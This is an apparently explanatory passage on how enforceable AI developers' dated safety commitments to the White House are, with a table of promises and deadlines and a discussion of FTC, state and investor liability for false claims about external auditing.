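At the December meeting, the companies agreed to dates, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. A dated promise is easier to enforce as a statement to consumers because an investigator can check whether the company kept it. Some commitments in the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, are much firmer than others.

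| Promise | Deadline | How easily could an investigator prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Easily if there is no team, but a very small one might count |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Easily, because there is either a contract or there isn't |
| Announce a plan for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Easily, because the announcement would be public |
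| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | With difficulty, if the company writes its own standards |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | With great difficulty, because the companies only "will aim to" do it |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, ask it a narrow question and receive the answer in 2028 without breaking any of these promises.

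Suppose a developer hires no auditor but tells customers that independent auditors monitor its models. The FTC or a state attorney general could treat that as an ordinary false claim. Many states also let customers sue over false advertising, which the FTC Act doesn't, although customers would usually have to show that the claim cost them money. If the developer put the claim in a share prospectus, investors might sue as well.

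The FTC would find it harder to bring a case based only on the accord. The companies made their promises to the President, and few people read the accord before choosing a chatbot, so the FTC would struggle to show that the promises affected consumers' choices. The case would be stronger if a company had repeated the promise on its website or in a sales pitch to hospitals.

Duball noticed that Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI misuse. Ferguson leads the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which should help him learn of a missed deadline. But he also works closely with the White House, which negotiated the deal, and may not want to sue a company it considers cooperative, a conflict that state attorneys general don't have.

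A developer can also avoid liability by changing its promise. If it announced that it no longer planned to use outside auditors, the FTC would find it hard to call later releases deceptive, except perhaps to customers who had already paid for a year's service because of the original promise.
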